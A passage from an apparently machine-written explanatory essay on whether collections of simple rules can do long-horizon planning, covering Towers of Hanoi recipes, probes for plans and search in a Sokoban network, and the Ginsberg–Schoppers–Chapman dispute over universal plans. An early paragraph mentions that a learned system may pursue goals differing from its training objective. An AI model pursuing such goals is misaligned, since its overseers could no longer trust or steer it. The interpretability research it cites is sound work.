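# Whether systems made of many simple rules can plan over long horizons

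## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Long-horizon planning means choosing actions now for the sake of results many steps later. On the usual account, a person or machine does this by search, which means considering several courses of action, predicting where each would lead, and picking the best. On a rival account, a large collection of simple rules, each tying some feature of the situation to a response, might happen to pick good moves step after step, and someone who saw only the moves could mistake the result for foresight. Researchers disagree about how much such rules can achieve, and about whether the two accounts still differ once the rules are numerous, feed into one another and have some memory.

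The disagreement matters in practice for AI. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) note in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that a system which has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning may adopt goals that differ from its training objective. Checking for such goals requires knowing whether the system reasons towards them at all or only has habits that worked during training.

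A bicycle ride can illustrate most of the terms. Suppose a cyclist wants to reach the railway station in a town she has never visited. She can follow the station signs at each junction. This is a policy, a mapping from the current situation (and the goal) to the next action. Her policy is reactive because she needs no memory of earlier junctions and never considers later ones. Alternatively, she can search by tracing several routes on a map, estimating how long each would take and choosing the quickest. The map is her world model, which she uses to predict what an action would lead to. The horizon is the number of dependent steps between a decision and the outcome that matters. If a wrong turn now makes her miss a train fifteen junctions later, the horizon of that turn is fifteen. The navigation program in her phone is a general optimiser because it applies the same search procedure to whatever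 map and destination she gives it.

A cyclist who checks the map at every junction also has a policy in the broad sense, because something determines her next turn. The dispute is therefore about how a system produces its next action.

These terms come from the psychology of problem solving. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied human and computer problem solving together, treated a problem as a set of states and a set of operators that turn one state into another (Anderson, 1993). An operator has a condition (there must be a street between the two junctions) and an effect (the cyclist is now at the other junction). Newell and Simon usually took a state to be an internal coding of the world. This coding lets a solver apply an operator mentally and inspect the result before moving, and search depends on that ability.

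### Three arrangements of rules

A rule, or simple heuristic, is a local step that takes little computation and maps some features of the situation to an action or an intermediate signal, without comparing possible futures. Rules can contribute to long-horizon behaviour in three ways, which arguments about "heuristics" often conflate.

In the simplest arrangement, the rules choose the actions directly. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, give the example of a player catching a ball that is already high in the air. The player fixes her gaze on the ball, starts running, and adjusts her speed to keep the angle of her gaze constant. She reaches the spot where the ball comes down without having predicted it. The biologist Richard Dawkins had written that a catcher behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations for the ball's path. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that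 there is no evidence that brains do the equivalent calculation, and that experiments show players relying on heuristics of this sort.

A rule can also guide a search. The cyclist's phone cannot examine every route across a country, so it might first explore streets that reduce the straight-line distance to the station. That distance is an evaluation heuristic, a quick estimate of how good a state is or how far it is from the goal. It only ranks options, so a search has to generate them. Early AI researchers mostly used the word "heuristic" in connection with search. Marvin Minsky's survey of what he called heuristic programming listed search, planning, pattern recognition, learning and induction among its main problems. When a writer in that tradition credits a program's success to heuristics, the program very probably uses search.

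The most troublesome arrangement is a search whose parts are themselves simple rules. Suppose a clerk stands at every junction in the town with a small board. The clerk at the station writes 0. Every other clerk repeatedly looks at the boards at neighbouring junctions, adds to each number the minutes it takes to ride there, and writes down the smallest total. A clerk four minutes from a board marked 6 and two minutes from a board marked 9 writes 10. After enough rounds, every board shows the shortest riding time to the station, and a cyclist who always rides towards the neighbour that produced the smallest total takes the quickest route. Each clerk only adds and compares numbers and never sees a route longer than one street, but because the clerks keep reading each other's boards, their numbers become estimates of whole journeys. A trained neural network could in principle work like this,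 with banks of simple units in place of clerks. Finding simple rules inside a network would therefore leave open whether the network searches.

### The Towers of Hanoi

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle shows how well rules that choose actions directly can handle long tasks. It has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever placing a disc on a smaller one.

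The textbook solution is recursive. The largest disc can move only when no disc is on top of it and its destination peg is empty, so all the smaller discs must first go to the spare peg. Then the largest disc moves, and the smaller ones go on top of it. If a stack of *n* discs takes T moves, a stack of *n* + 1 takes 2T + 1, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2ⁿ − 1. Twenty discs therefore take 1,048,575 moves. Allouche and Shallit (2009), in *The Tower of Hanoi and Finite Automata*, note that an easy induction proves the formula and shows that no shorter solution exists.

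Playing with the recursive solution leads to a much simpler recipe, which Allouche and Shallit trace to Raoul Olive, a nephew of Édouard Lucas, the puzzle's inventor. It consists of two rules in alternation:

1. Move the smallest disc one peg onward in a fixed cyclic direction (from I to II, from II to III, from III to I).
2. Make the only legal move that does not touch the smallest disc.

With three discs on peg I, the recipe produces these seven moves and rebuilds the stack on peg II.

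| Move | Disc | From | To | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | smallest | I | II | 1 |
| 2 | middle | I | III | 2 |
| 3 | smallest | II | III | 1 |
| 4 | largest | I | II | 1's partner, rule 2 |
| 5 | smallest | III | I | 1 |
| 6 | middle | III | II | 2 |
| 7 | smallest | I | II | 1 |

The player chooses the direction of the cycle before the first move. The cycle above ends on peg II if the number of discs is odd and on peg III if it is even, and the reverse cycle swaps the two destinations. After that, the player needs one bit of memory to record whether the last move touched the smallest disc, and on every second move must look at the two pegs without that disc. Each step is easy and the player never compares two possible futures, even though the plan for twenty discs runs to more than a million dependent steps.

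Finding the recipe took insight into the structure of the puzzle, but following it does not. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) separate these two abilities in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Each time they call a language model to work on the twenty-disc puzzle, they give it the strategy, the current position and the previous move.

The recipe is also limited to certain starting positions. It works from the standard start, with all the discs on one peg, but a single misplaced disc can make it fail. For example, it fails with three discs if the smallest starts on peg III and the other two on peg I, with peg II still the goal. If the player begins with rule 1, the smallest disc goes back to peg I, the starting stack is complete again, and rule 2 has no legal move. If the player begins with rule 2, the two smaller discs move around the pegs and return to the same position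 after six moves, while the largest never moves. A seven-move solution exists from that position, but it begins by moving the smallest disc in the opposite direction to the one rule 1 requires.

An observer also cannot tell from perfect play how a player arrives at the moves. McAllister (1985), in *Problem Solving and Beginning Programming*, summarises an analysis in which Simon distinguished four or five strategies that all solve the puzzle in the minimum number of moves. Some rely on understanding the puzzle's logical structure, others on regularities in the sequence of moves or on the memory of a past success. Simon observed that the strategies make different demands on short-term memory and require different concepts and perceptual tests. An observer can see these differences only when something disturbs the player's routine.

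### The heuristics hypothesis

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 post on the web forum LessWrong, makes the boldest case for rules. It is about neural networks, which compute in layers. The post defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function that the network has learned from its training data. One example adds to the signal for "dog" if the network has detected a dog's ears and a dog's snout. Another is a lookup from "Michael Jordan" to "professional basketball player". Every layer contains many such functions, and later layers use their outputs.

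The author makes two claims about bags of heuristics. The first, "all there is", is that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of what networks compute, and that networks handle new inputs by combining learned heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. The second, "all you need", which the author holds with less confidence, is that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them would be enough to reach and surpass human-level AI. The post also quotes an earlier view of Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who expected the heuristics in systems trained by reward to become increasingly general without ever separating into an objective, a world model and a search procedure. On that view, very capable systems might never contain a general optimiser.

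The post allows that language models may search or plan, and proposes thinking of this process as implemented by heuristics, as in the arrangement of the clerks with their boards. This makes the position easier to defend but less useful for prediction. The author concedes that if the bag can be any size, almost anything decomposes into heuristics that feed into one another, so the hypothesis is compatible with every forecast of how future systems will behave. For example, a computer running a chess program that examines millions of positions consists entirely of logic gates, each a trivial rule on one or two bits. Calling this computer a bag of rules is accurate but leaves out that it searches.

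The author answers that the real claim is that people will be able to understand the pieces and how they work together, and that this claim could turn out false. The author also guesses that a single run of a network from input to output might involve a thousand to a million heuristics, which other AI systems could help sort. But the logic gates count against this answer too. Every gate is clear, yet a reader could learn almost nothing about the program running on a processor from a list of all its gates. The hypothesis becomes a substantive claim about planning only when someone limits the bag, for instance by specifying how many rules it holds, what each may depend on, or what the rules must fail to do.

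### What counts as a plan, and what counts as search

To make the question more precise, we need definitions that a network could fail to meet. Taufeeque and colleagues provide them in their study of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. Earlier researchers had said that this type of network plans, but they did not say precisely what they meant. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish three things.

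A *plan* is a sequence of future actions aₜ, for all times t later than the present time t₀. This definition is broad, since anything that goes on to act has a plan.

A *causally represented plan* is one that an outsider can read from the system's present internal state and change by changing that state. Let zₜ be the network's internal activity now, sₖ a hypothetical state of the puzzle at a later time k, aₖ the network's action at that time, and m a simple model such as a logistic regression. A small model trained to read information from a network, as m is here, is called a probe. The first condition, prediction, is that aₖ ≈ m(zₜ, sₖ) on average, meaning that the probe predicts the later action accurately enough from the present activity and the later state. The second condition, causality, is that when an experimenter deliberately changes zₜ, which is called an intervention, the later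 actions change as the probe predicts. This condition matters because a probe may pick up information that the network carries but never uses.

*Search* is a decision-making process that generates several possible plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes, and selects the plan with the highest value. The plans may be partial or cover only a few steps, and the evaluation may use heuristics or a partial model of the world, but the system must contain competing plans and choose among them.

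A system can therefore hold a plan without having searched for it. On a loose reading, even the two-rule recipe for Hanoi has a causally represented plan. The player stores the smallest disc's cyclic direction from the start. Anyone who knows that direction and the number of a later odd move can say which way the disc will go, and reversing the stored direction reverses all the disc's later moves. Yet the player has weighed no alternatives. Similarly, Taufeeque and colleagues report strong evidence that their network represents a plan, but very limited evidence that it searches.

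### Four tests

With these definitions, observation can at least partly determine whether a system uses rules or search. Four tests provide evidence, but none is conclusive on its own.

**Unseen configurations.** A system that searches with a correct world model should cope with positions it has never met. The twenty-disc puzzle has 3²⁰ legal arrangements, about 3.5 billion, and the shortest solution from the standard start passes through roughly one in 3,300 of them. The alternating rules know nothing of the rest. Failure outside the familiar positions is good evidence of a narrow routine, but success is weaker evidence of search, because a better routine may exist. For Hanoi it does:

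- Begin with the largest disc and the goal peg.
- If the disc is already on the peg where it should be, pass to the next smaller disc and keep the same peg in mind.
- If it is elsewhere, note that it should move to that peg, and for the next smaller disc keep in mind the third peg, the one that is neither the larger disc's position nor its destination.
- After the smallest disc, make the last move noted.

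Repeated before each move, this single pass down the discs gives the shortest solution from every legal arrangement, and it still compares no futures.

**Thinking time** is extra computation before acting, with the system's parameters unchanged. In the Sokoban study, the network gets thinking steps, during which it receives the same observation repeatedly and the environment does not carry out its actions. A pause doesn't help a player who follows the alternating rules, but a searcher can use it to examine more routes or look further along each. The clerks also gain from extra rounds. But a system could also improve by using the time to extend and correct a single plan, without considering alternatives. A gain from thinking time therefore shows that some useful computation continues before the action, but not what kind.

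Comparison of candidate plans is the evidence that comes closest to the definition of search. An investigator would need to find two or more candidate plans in the system's internal activity, an estimate of each plan's worth, and a choice that follows the estimates, so that intervening on an estimate changes the choice. A negative result is hard to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and did not find one, but they have low confidence in their conclusion that the network does not search, since it might search with a different heuristic. Evidence for simple heuristics also calls for caution. According to the LessWrong post, researchers can recover simple heuristics more easily than complex structures, so the published evidence will tend to favour them.

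**Growth of the rule set.** The last test is how many distinct rules a system needs as the problem gets larger. A table with one entry for every arrangement of the Hanoi discs has 27 entries for three discs and about 3.5 billion for twenty, while the alternating recipe has two rules at every size. Allouche and Shallit describe a method that a player can follow without looking at the discs. Each of the six possible moves between pegs has a fixed pair of moves that replaces it. The player starts with the move from peg I to peg II and repeatedly replaces every move with its pair, which generates the whole solution. The same six replacements work for any number of discs.

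This test addresses the triviality objection by measuring how the number of rules grows with problem size. If the number of rules must grow as fast as the number of positions, the system is storing reactions. If a small set of rules solves ever larger problems, it amounts to an algorithm, and the other tests have to show whether that algorithm searches. The count must separate distinct rules from copies and running time. A larger town needs more clerks and more rounds, but every clerk still follows the same instruction. The count must also cover several problem sizes, because a big enough table can solve any finite puzzle of a single size.

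## The counting argument against stored reactions, and the replies

The alternating recipe for the Towers of Hanoi covers only a small share of the possible positions. One remedy is to prepare a response to every position in advance. Marcel Schoppers proposed this approach for robots in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), which set off a dispute about whether a machine could store so many reactions.

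### Universal plans

Classical planning programs took an initial state and a goal, and returned a sequence of actions leading from one to the other. Schoppers's planner received only the goal. Since it had no information about where the robot would start or what would happen along the way, it had to specify a reaction to each kind of situation that might arise. Schoppers called the result a universal plan.

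Suppose a robot works at a table with lettered blocks, and its goal is to have block A directly on block B. A universal plan for this goal could consist of four lines, which the robot goes through from the top before every move, acting on the first that applies:

- If A is on B, stop.
- If any block is on top of A, move the topmost block of that pile to the table.
- If any block is on top of B, do the same with that pile.
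- Otherwise, put A on B.

These lines work from any starting arrangement, even if something interferes along the way. Schoppers's example involved a baby who wanders about, knocking blocks over and moving them. If the baby knocks A off B, a different line applies, and the robot carries on without making a new plan. One universal plan therefore covers every classical plan with the same goal, and events determine which part of it the robot carries out. A planning program still has to search, but it does so before the robot starts to act.

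Schoppers also wanted to build large universal plans from small ones. His doctoral thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), describes a technique called confinement, which limits the circumstances in which a plan may run. With confinement, a plan to achieve two goals together can reuse the separate plans for each goal unchanged, even when the goals conflict.

### Ginsberg's count

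In *Universal Planning* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg objected that universal plans would be far too big. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to primitive actions, which the robot can execute immediately. "Stop and work out what to do" therefore doesn't qualify as a primitive action. He considered only the space needed to store the plan, not the work needed to produce it.

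A table with one row per situation would be a wasteful way to store a plan, so Ginsberg allowed a more compact form. He supposed that the plan is a circuit of logic gates with two inputs each. He then compared the number of possible plans with the number of possible circuits:

1. A robot with *n* sensors, each reading on or off, can face 2ⁿ situations. Ginsberg assumes here that every combination of readings can occur, and that the readings contain enough information to determine the right action.
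2. If the robot has *a* actuators, each on or off, it can respond to a situation in 2ᵃ ways. A plan picks one response for every situation, so there are 2^(*a* × 2ⁿ) plans.
3. To specify a circuit of *g* gates, a designer chooses a type for each gate and a source for each connection. A gate can receive four combinations of inputs and must give on or off for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 types. There are 2*g* + *a* connections (two into each gate and one into each actuator), and each can come from any of the *g* gates or *n* sensors. This gives at most 16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + *a*) circuits.
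4. Each circuit implements only one plan. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit of that size. Setting the two numbers equal and solving for *g* gives the size that a typical plan needs.

With two sensors and one yes/no action, there are four situations and 16 plans. These are the 16 types of two-input gate, so a single gate can implement any plan. A third sensor doubles the situations to eight and squares the number of plans to 256. Every further sensor squares the number of plans again, and there are enough circuits to implement them all only if the number of gates almost doubles each time. Ginsberg concluded that a typical plan for n sensors needs on the order of 2ⁿ gates.

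For a robot with 30 sensors that only has to decide whether or not to act, there are 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 situations. Taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides turns the comparison into

4*g* + (2*g* + 1) × log₂(*g* + 30) = 1,073,741,824.

The solution is about 20.4 million gates. As a check, log₂ of 20.4 million is about 24.3, so each gate contributes about 4 + 2 × 24.3 = 52.6 to the left-hand side, and 20.4 million times 52.6 is about 1.07 billion. The circuit is much smaller than the table, with about one gate for every 53 rows, but it grows almost as fast.

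| Sensors | Situations | Gates for a typical plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 60 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 31,000 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 20.4 million |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 15 billion |

A modern chip has room for the 20 million gates that a typical plan for 30 on/off sensors would need. But 30 sensors are very few for a robot. Even a black-and-white camera with ten rows of ten pixels amounts to 100 sensors, and a typical plan for 100 sensors would need about 7 × 10²⁷ gates.

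The argument applies to almost all plans. There are at most 2^(505 million) different circuits of ten million gates, about half the required size, while the 30-sensor robot has 2^(1,074 million) possible plans. The chance that ten million gates could implement a randomly chosen plan is therefore less than one in 2^(568 million).

### Approximate plans and calls to a planner

A robot can usually tolerate small errors, such as moving 1.5 inches instead of 1.6. Ginsberg replied that this tolerance does not help in general. Even if the designer merges all the actions into one, so that the circuit only has to indicate whether the robot should act, the number of gates is exponential in the number of sensors. The 20.4 million gates above are for this case.

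Another compromise is to let the circuit give completely wrong answers in some situations, but the same kind of counting shows that this saves little. Suppose the 30-sensor robot may err in a tenth of all situations, which is more than 100 million of them. One circuit can then stand in for every plan that differs from its own behaviour in at most a tenth of the situations, and there are roughly 2^(0.47 × 2³⁰) such plans. Covering all possible plans still takes roughly 2^(0.53 × 2³⁰) different circuits, which is only possible if the circuits can have about 11 million gates. In a typical plan, the right action in one situation gives no information about the right action in another, so the circuit has to store most of these actions one by one.

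Ginsberg saw two options for designers who accept that the complete plan won't fit. One is to build an approximate plan and let the robot follow it everywhere, knowing that some of its actions will have nothing to do with its goal. He thought this reasonable for walking or playing a video game, where a fast response matters most. But such a robot can't easily improve its choice by spending more effort on it. Ginsberg suggested that the ability to do so, which the thinking-time test measures, distinguishes cognitive from noncognitive behaviour.

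Alternatively, designers can include "now plan" among the actions, as the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed. Ginsberg agreed that this avoids the problem, but he thought it reduced the stored rules to a compact record of plans the agent already has. The rules must also explicitly label the situations in which the robot should call the planner. Ginsberg doubted that better storage would help much. Schoppers had shown that a decision tree could cut the time needed to find the right stored plan by about 30 per cent, but Ginsberg expected most of the time to be spent deciding what to do when no stored plan applies.

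### Chapman's reply

Ginsberg classed Pengi, a program by David Chapman and Philip Agre that played a video game, as an approximate universal plan. In *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), Chapman replied that the counting argument did not apply to Pengi because real tasks have structure and Pengi has memory.

Chapman pointed out that the count applies to arbitrary functions, whether or not their inputs are sensor readings and their outputs are actions. By the same reasoning, vision would require computation that grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and business data processing would require computation that grows exponentially with the number of records. Yet computers process data without difficulty, because the functions involved are far from arbitrary. Many conceivable inputs never occur, and a system can sort the rest into categories with fairly little computation.

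Ginsberg had already relied on structure in the environment. A planning program also runs on a collection of gates, so he had to explain why his count did not make planning impossible too. He answered that people manage to figure out what to do, that a machine might emulate them, and that this depends on the environment behaving predictably. Chapman quoted this passage in reply and added that finding and exploiting such regularities is most of the work of designing a system like Pengi.

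The disagreement is therefore about how much structure ordinary tasks have. Ginsberg was pessimistic, and used the baby in Schoppers's example to explain why. If the baby keeps moving the first block while he fetches the second, he might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. He might also discipline the baby, but that works better if the baby is his own, so the right action depends on facts unrelated to the blocks' positions. In chess, moving one piece by one square can change which move is best. Ginsberg argued that Schoppers needed to give a reason to think that robots' tasks would have a more convenient structure.

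Pengi plays a game in which a penguin and a number of bees move around a grid of ice blocks, and each side can kill the other by kicking a block at it. In *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, Chapman told Brian Marick that the part of Pengi that chooses actions consists of logic gates with no memory. But a simulated visual system keeps markers on a few important objects as they move, so Pengi can respond differently to the same image depending on where its markers are. For this reason Chapman rejected the description of Pengi as reactive.

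Pengi can also carry out manoeuvres of several steps without storing them as a sequence. To set a trap for a bee, the penguin kicks a block so that it stops in line with the bee, runs after the block, and kicks it again. The visual system detects the initial arrangement of blocks, and the gates respond with the first kick. If the bee stays put, the kick produces a new arrangement, and the gates respond with the next step. If the bee wanders off, the new arrangement never appears and Pengi does something else.

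Chapman supported the general point with a result by John Tsotsos, who studied how much computation vision requires. Tsotsos showed that a visual system with no memory and no restrictions on its input would need exponentially many circuit elements, and that a small amount of memory can reduce this to a number proportional to the number of pixels.

### Blockhead

Ginsberg had offered the test case of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 possible arrangements, and a universal plan must give an action for each. Nilsson had found a universal plan for the task, but only by adding two special sensors. One reported how much of the word was already in place, and the other reported which block to move first to clear a given block. Ginsberg remarked that the result was hardly surprising with such sensors.

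Chapman answered with a program called Blockhead. He generalized the task so that Blockhead copies whatever stack is furthest to the right. He demonstrated the program with 45 blocks, for which he counted 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, configurations, and reported that it acts correctly in all of them.

Blockhead chooses its actions with a circuit of 152 gates. The circuit gets its information from a visual system with five movable markers, and it can't see places without a marker. The visual system reports whether each marker is over a block, the table or empty space, which letter is on the block, and whether two markers are in the same place. The circuit can make the visual system move one marker to another's location, move a marker a given distance, jump a marker to the next object in some direction, or find a place with a given property, such as a block with the letter *k*. The only physical action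 is to put one marked block on top of another or on the table.

Two of the markers keep the place on the table where Blockhead puts unwanted blocks and the place where the copy is growing. The other three mark the current block of the model, the block that Blockhead wants to use next, and the top of the pile above that block. The program then works as follows:

1. It puts the model marker on any block, moves it down until it reaches the table, and moves it back up by one block. It then jumps the marker to the right until there is nothing further to jump to. The marker is now on the bottom block of the stack to copy.
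2. It reads the letter there and finds a block with the same letter to use in the copy.
3. It moves another marker up from that block until it reaches empty space, and back down by one. If this marker is on the wanted block itself, nothing is on top of it. Otherwise, Blockhead moves the top block to the table and repeats this step.
4. It puts the wanted block on the copy.
5. It moves the model marker up by one block. If the marker is now over empty space, the copy is complete. If not, Blockhead returns to step 2.

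Blockhead needs so few gates because its routine ignores nearly everything about how the blocks are arranged. When it clears a pile, the order and identity of the blocks don't matter, since they all go on the table. Chapman blamed the apparent difficulty of the task on the database that AI programs usually used to record which block is on which. A program that stores all these facts has to deal with an enormous number of states, while Blockhead keeps track of only five places.

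The gates depend heavily on the visual system, which raises the suspicion that Chapman, like Nilsson, built the answer into the sensors. He admitted that the visual system doesn't process images and reads the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation. But its operations are much more general than Nilsson's sensors. According to Chapman, all of them except the handling of letters are compatible with what scientists know about human vision, and colours could replace the letters. The 152 gates determine which block to move next, and none of the visual operations reports it.

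Blockhead also solves an easy version of the task, because it doesn't try to find the shortest sequence of moves. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* shows that in a basic blocks world, finding some plan is easy but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

### Schoppers's replies

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) compared universal plans to a cache, where a computer stores results so that it doesn't have to work them out again. A cache takes up space but saves time on average. Schoppers thought that Ginsberg had argued from one extreme, where the agent stores almost nothing and spends time on every decision. He considered both this extreme and its opposite undesirable, but was willing to use more space. On this view, the designer has to decide which reactions are worth storing, and it matters less that nobody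 can store them all.

Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, later disputed the size estimate itself, objecting to the assumption that every combination of sensor readings can occur. Suppose a robot has one sensor for each statement of the form "block x is on block y". With nine blocks this makes 72 sensors and 2⁷² (almost 5 × 10²¹) combinations, but most are impossible, for instance because a block cannot rest on two others at once. Schoppers therefore counted only the *w* states the world can be in, and estimated that an average plan grows in proportion to *w*/log *w*.

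This correction alone does not make plans small. Schoppers estimated *w* at about Nᴺ for a Blocks World of N blocks, which is 387 million for nine blocks and about 10⁷⁴ for 45. But he found that actual universal plans grow only in proportion to N³, which is 729 for nine blocks and 91,125 for 45.

He attributed the difference to variables, placeholders that the robot fills in while acting. "The topmost block of that pile", in the four-line plan above, is a variable. Without it, the plan would need a separate line for every block that might be on top. Pengi's and Blockhead's markers serve the same purpose. Pengi's gates, for example, respond to "the block I am about to kick", whichever block that is.

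Schoppers also gave a general formula for the expected size of a plan with variables, (*w*/log *w*)^*k*, where *k* = 1/logₚ(*p* + (*b* − 1)*v*). Here *p* is the number of preconditions of each action, *v* is how many of these introduce a new variable, and *b* is the number of objects each variable can stand for. With three preconditions, one new variable and ten possible objects, *k* is about 0.44, so a plan of size ten billion shrinks to about 26,000. If no precondition introduces a variable, *k* is 1 and the plan does not shrink. The reduction thus depends on the robot being able to treat many objects alike, but Ginsberg chose his chess and baby examples because small differences matter in them.

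### How far the count reaches

Ginsberg's count correctly shows that most functions from situations to actions are too complicated to store, but it leaves open whether the functions a robot needs are among them. Blockhead's task, for example, looks hopeless judging by its number of configurations, yet it takes 152 gates plus a visual system. Jonsson and Backstrom judged in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* that the exchange had not settled the question formally. They proved, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that some structured problems have no universal plan that is both small and fast, even if the plan can use variables.

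The counting argument also applies to search as much as to rules. A typical plan for the 30-sensor robot contains about 1.07 billion bits, or 134 megabytes, and no shorter program can produce it, whether the program looks up reactions or searches. Memory doesn't change this, because there are only so many different machines of a given size, with or without memory. Chapman's point about memory is therefore not a separate answer to the counting argument. Memory helps with structured tasks, where a system can reuse the same few gates at many successive steps, as Blockhead does.

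A planner's advantage must instead be that it can exploit the structure of a new problem when the problem arises, whereas the designer of a set of rules has to find that structure beforehand. Chapman saw that Blockhead could build the copy from the bottom up, one block at a time, and that unwanted blocks could always go on the table. The 152 gates only carry out this idea. If the table had no free space, this way of clearing blocks would fail, and someone would have to devise another routine. Chapman wrote Blockhead in a day and called both the program and the problem trivial, so its success is weak evidence about tasks that nobody yet knows how to decompose.

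Chapman also acknowledged that Pengi is domain-specific, doesn't improve with practice, and can't recognize some kinds of novel situation. He attributed these limits to Pengi rather than to the approach, and hoped that learning new skills from practice would help. He told Marick that Pengi tracked moving objects better than people can but played much worse than a reasonably competent person, because he and Agre had given it only a few routines. He also accepted that many tasks require making and using plans. But he rejected the proposal to couple a classical planner with a reactive system, because he thought planning took too much computation and reactive systems didn't look far enough ahead for the combination to be useful.

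Ginsberg had never claimed that it was impractical to prepare for all the reasonably likely contingencies, or even the vaguely likely ones. His position therefore differs from Schoppers's caching proposal mainly in how much to store. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg 1989) begins with a distinction that he thought all three accepted. Pure reactive plans specify an action in every situation, while caching plans specify actions only in some and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Blockhead fits this division badly. It covers every configuration, as a pure reactive plan would, but its routine also stores the results of planning that Chapman had done himself.

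## Which planning problems a small set of rules can solve

Ginsberg's count can't show which planning problems allow a shortcut like Blockhead's. Complexity theorists ask which problems have a universal plan that is both small and fast. A plan is small if its size grows at most polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is fast if the time it takes to choose an action also grows at most polynomially.

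Selman (1994), in *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity*, applied this standard to the Blocks World. According to Jonsson and Backstrom, he showed that some Blocks World goals have no small and fast universal plan that always uses the fewest possible moves, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong. This result doesn't apply to agents that may use extra moves, like Blockhead. Allowing extra moves doesn't avoid the limit that Jonsson and Backstrom proved in 1996, because it concerns problems where a small and fast universal plan can't guarantee that the agent reaches the goal at all.

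### Short plans that are hard to find

Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a planning problem. Suppose a host has *n* possible guests and a list of requirements, each with three options, such as "invite Ann, or leave out Bob, or invite Carla". The host must decide about the guests so that every requirement has at least one of its options fulfilled. Anyone can check a finished guest list quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The planning version works like this:

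1. For each guest, the host can record "invited" or "left out", but not both. There are 2*n* such options, so there are at most (2*n*)³ = 8*n*³ different requirements.
2. The host has three kinds of action: invite an undecided guest, leave out an undecided guest, or tick off a requirement after taking one of its options. No action can be undone.
3. The goal is to have all 8*n*³ conceivable requirements ticked. Those that aren't on the host's list already have a tick at the start.
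4. Each action makes one new fact true, and no fact can become true twice. Any solution therefore has at most 8*n*³ + 2*n* steps.

The list of requirements only affects the starting state, so the actions and the goal are the same for every list with *n* guests, and one universal plan would have to handle all these lists. If that plan were small, fast and always successful where success is possible, a computer could solve 3SAT by following it from the starting state for a given list. After at most 8*n*³ + 2*n* quick steps, the computer would have either reached the goal or shown that no guest list works.

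The universal plan would then serve as a short hint that depends only on the number of guests. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1982 that if such hints made 3SAT fast to solve, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists believe that this hierarchy, an infinite series of problem classes, gets harder at every level and so doesn't collapse. The result covers even hints that no computer could calculate, so it applies however much work went into preparing the rules.

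The problem is difficult because the decisions interact and are final. Inviting Ann may fulfil a dozen requirements now and make another one impossible to fulfil later. The difficulty has nothing to do with a long horizon. With 100 guests and 430 requirements, no solution needs more than 530 steps, one for each guest and one for each requirement. Every action has at most two preconditions.

By contrast, *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, by Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, describes problems that have small, fast reactive plans even though their solutions can be exponentially long. In their encoding, the agent's actions imitate a computer with limited memory, with about three actions for each step of the computer. At most one action is possible in any state, so choosing the next action is easy however long the solution is.

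The 3SAT result concerns guarantees for all cases as problems grow. Some set of rules might still handle most of the guest lists that hosts actually face, and other methods might work on restricted problems. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, let universal plans use random numbers. This didn't remove the limit for planning in general, but they found a restricted class of problems for which small and fast randomised universal plans exist, under a definition of completeness that allows for chance. Solving problems in this class is as hard as planning in general. Fast means that the agent chooses each action quickly, however many actions it takes. When they compared their randomised planner with a standard one, neither was consistently faster.

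### Giving up size or speed

Conversely, Jonsson and Backstrom also proved that every problem in their formalism has a universal plan that always succeeds, provided the plan may be either large or slow.

A large plan can use a decision tree to store the right action for every state. The agent checks one fact at a time, so with 100 facts it finds the action after at most 100 checks, even though the tree may have 2¹⁰⁰ endpoints. A slow plan can be a short program that searches for a shortest route to the goal, carries out the first action, forgets the rest, and searches again. The program has the same size for every problem and uses a moderate amount of memory. It formally counts as a universal plan even though each choice may take exponential time.

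The planner inside this program has to find shortest routes, so that every action brings the agent one step closer to the goal. Jonsson and Backstrom give an example of how longer routes can fail, which amounts to an agent with two lamps whose goal is to have the first one on, with the second in either state. When the second lamp is on, the plan is to switch it off and then switch the first one on. When the second lamp is off, the plan is to switch it on and then switch the first one on. Both plans are correct, but the agent carries out only the first action before planning again, so it toggles the second lamp forever.

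If an algorithm can find a problem's shortest routes in polynomial time, the problem has a universal plan that is both small and fast. Jonsson and Backstrom left open whether this is also true of all problems where an algorithm can quickly find a route but not the shortest one.

### Width and the order of subgoals

The host's decisions can all restrict one another. In many other problems, an agent can pursue its subgoals nearly one at a time. *Width* measures how nearly a problem allows this. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) defines width by working backwards from the goal. Suppose block C is on block A, A is on block B, and a robot whose hand is empty has to clear B.

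1. Since A is on B, the last action must be to lift A. For this, A must be clear and the hand must be empty.
2. A isn't clear, because C is on it. C is clear and the hand is empty, so the robot can lift C.
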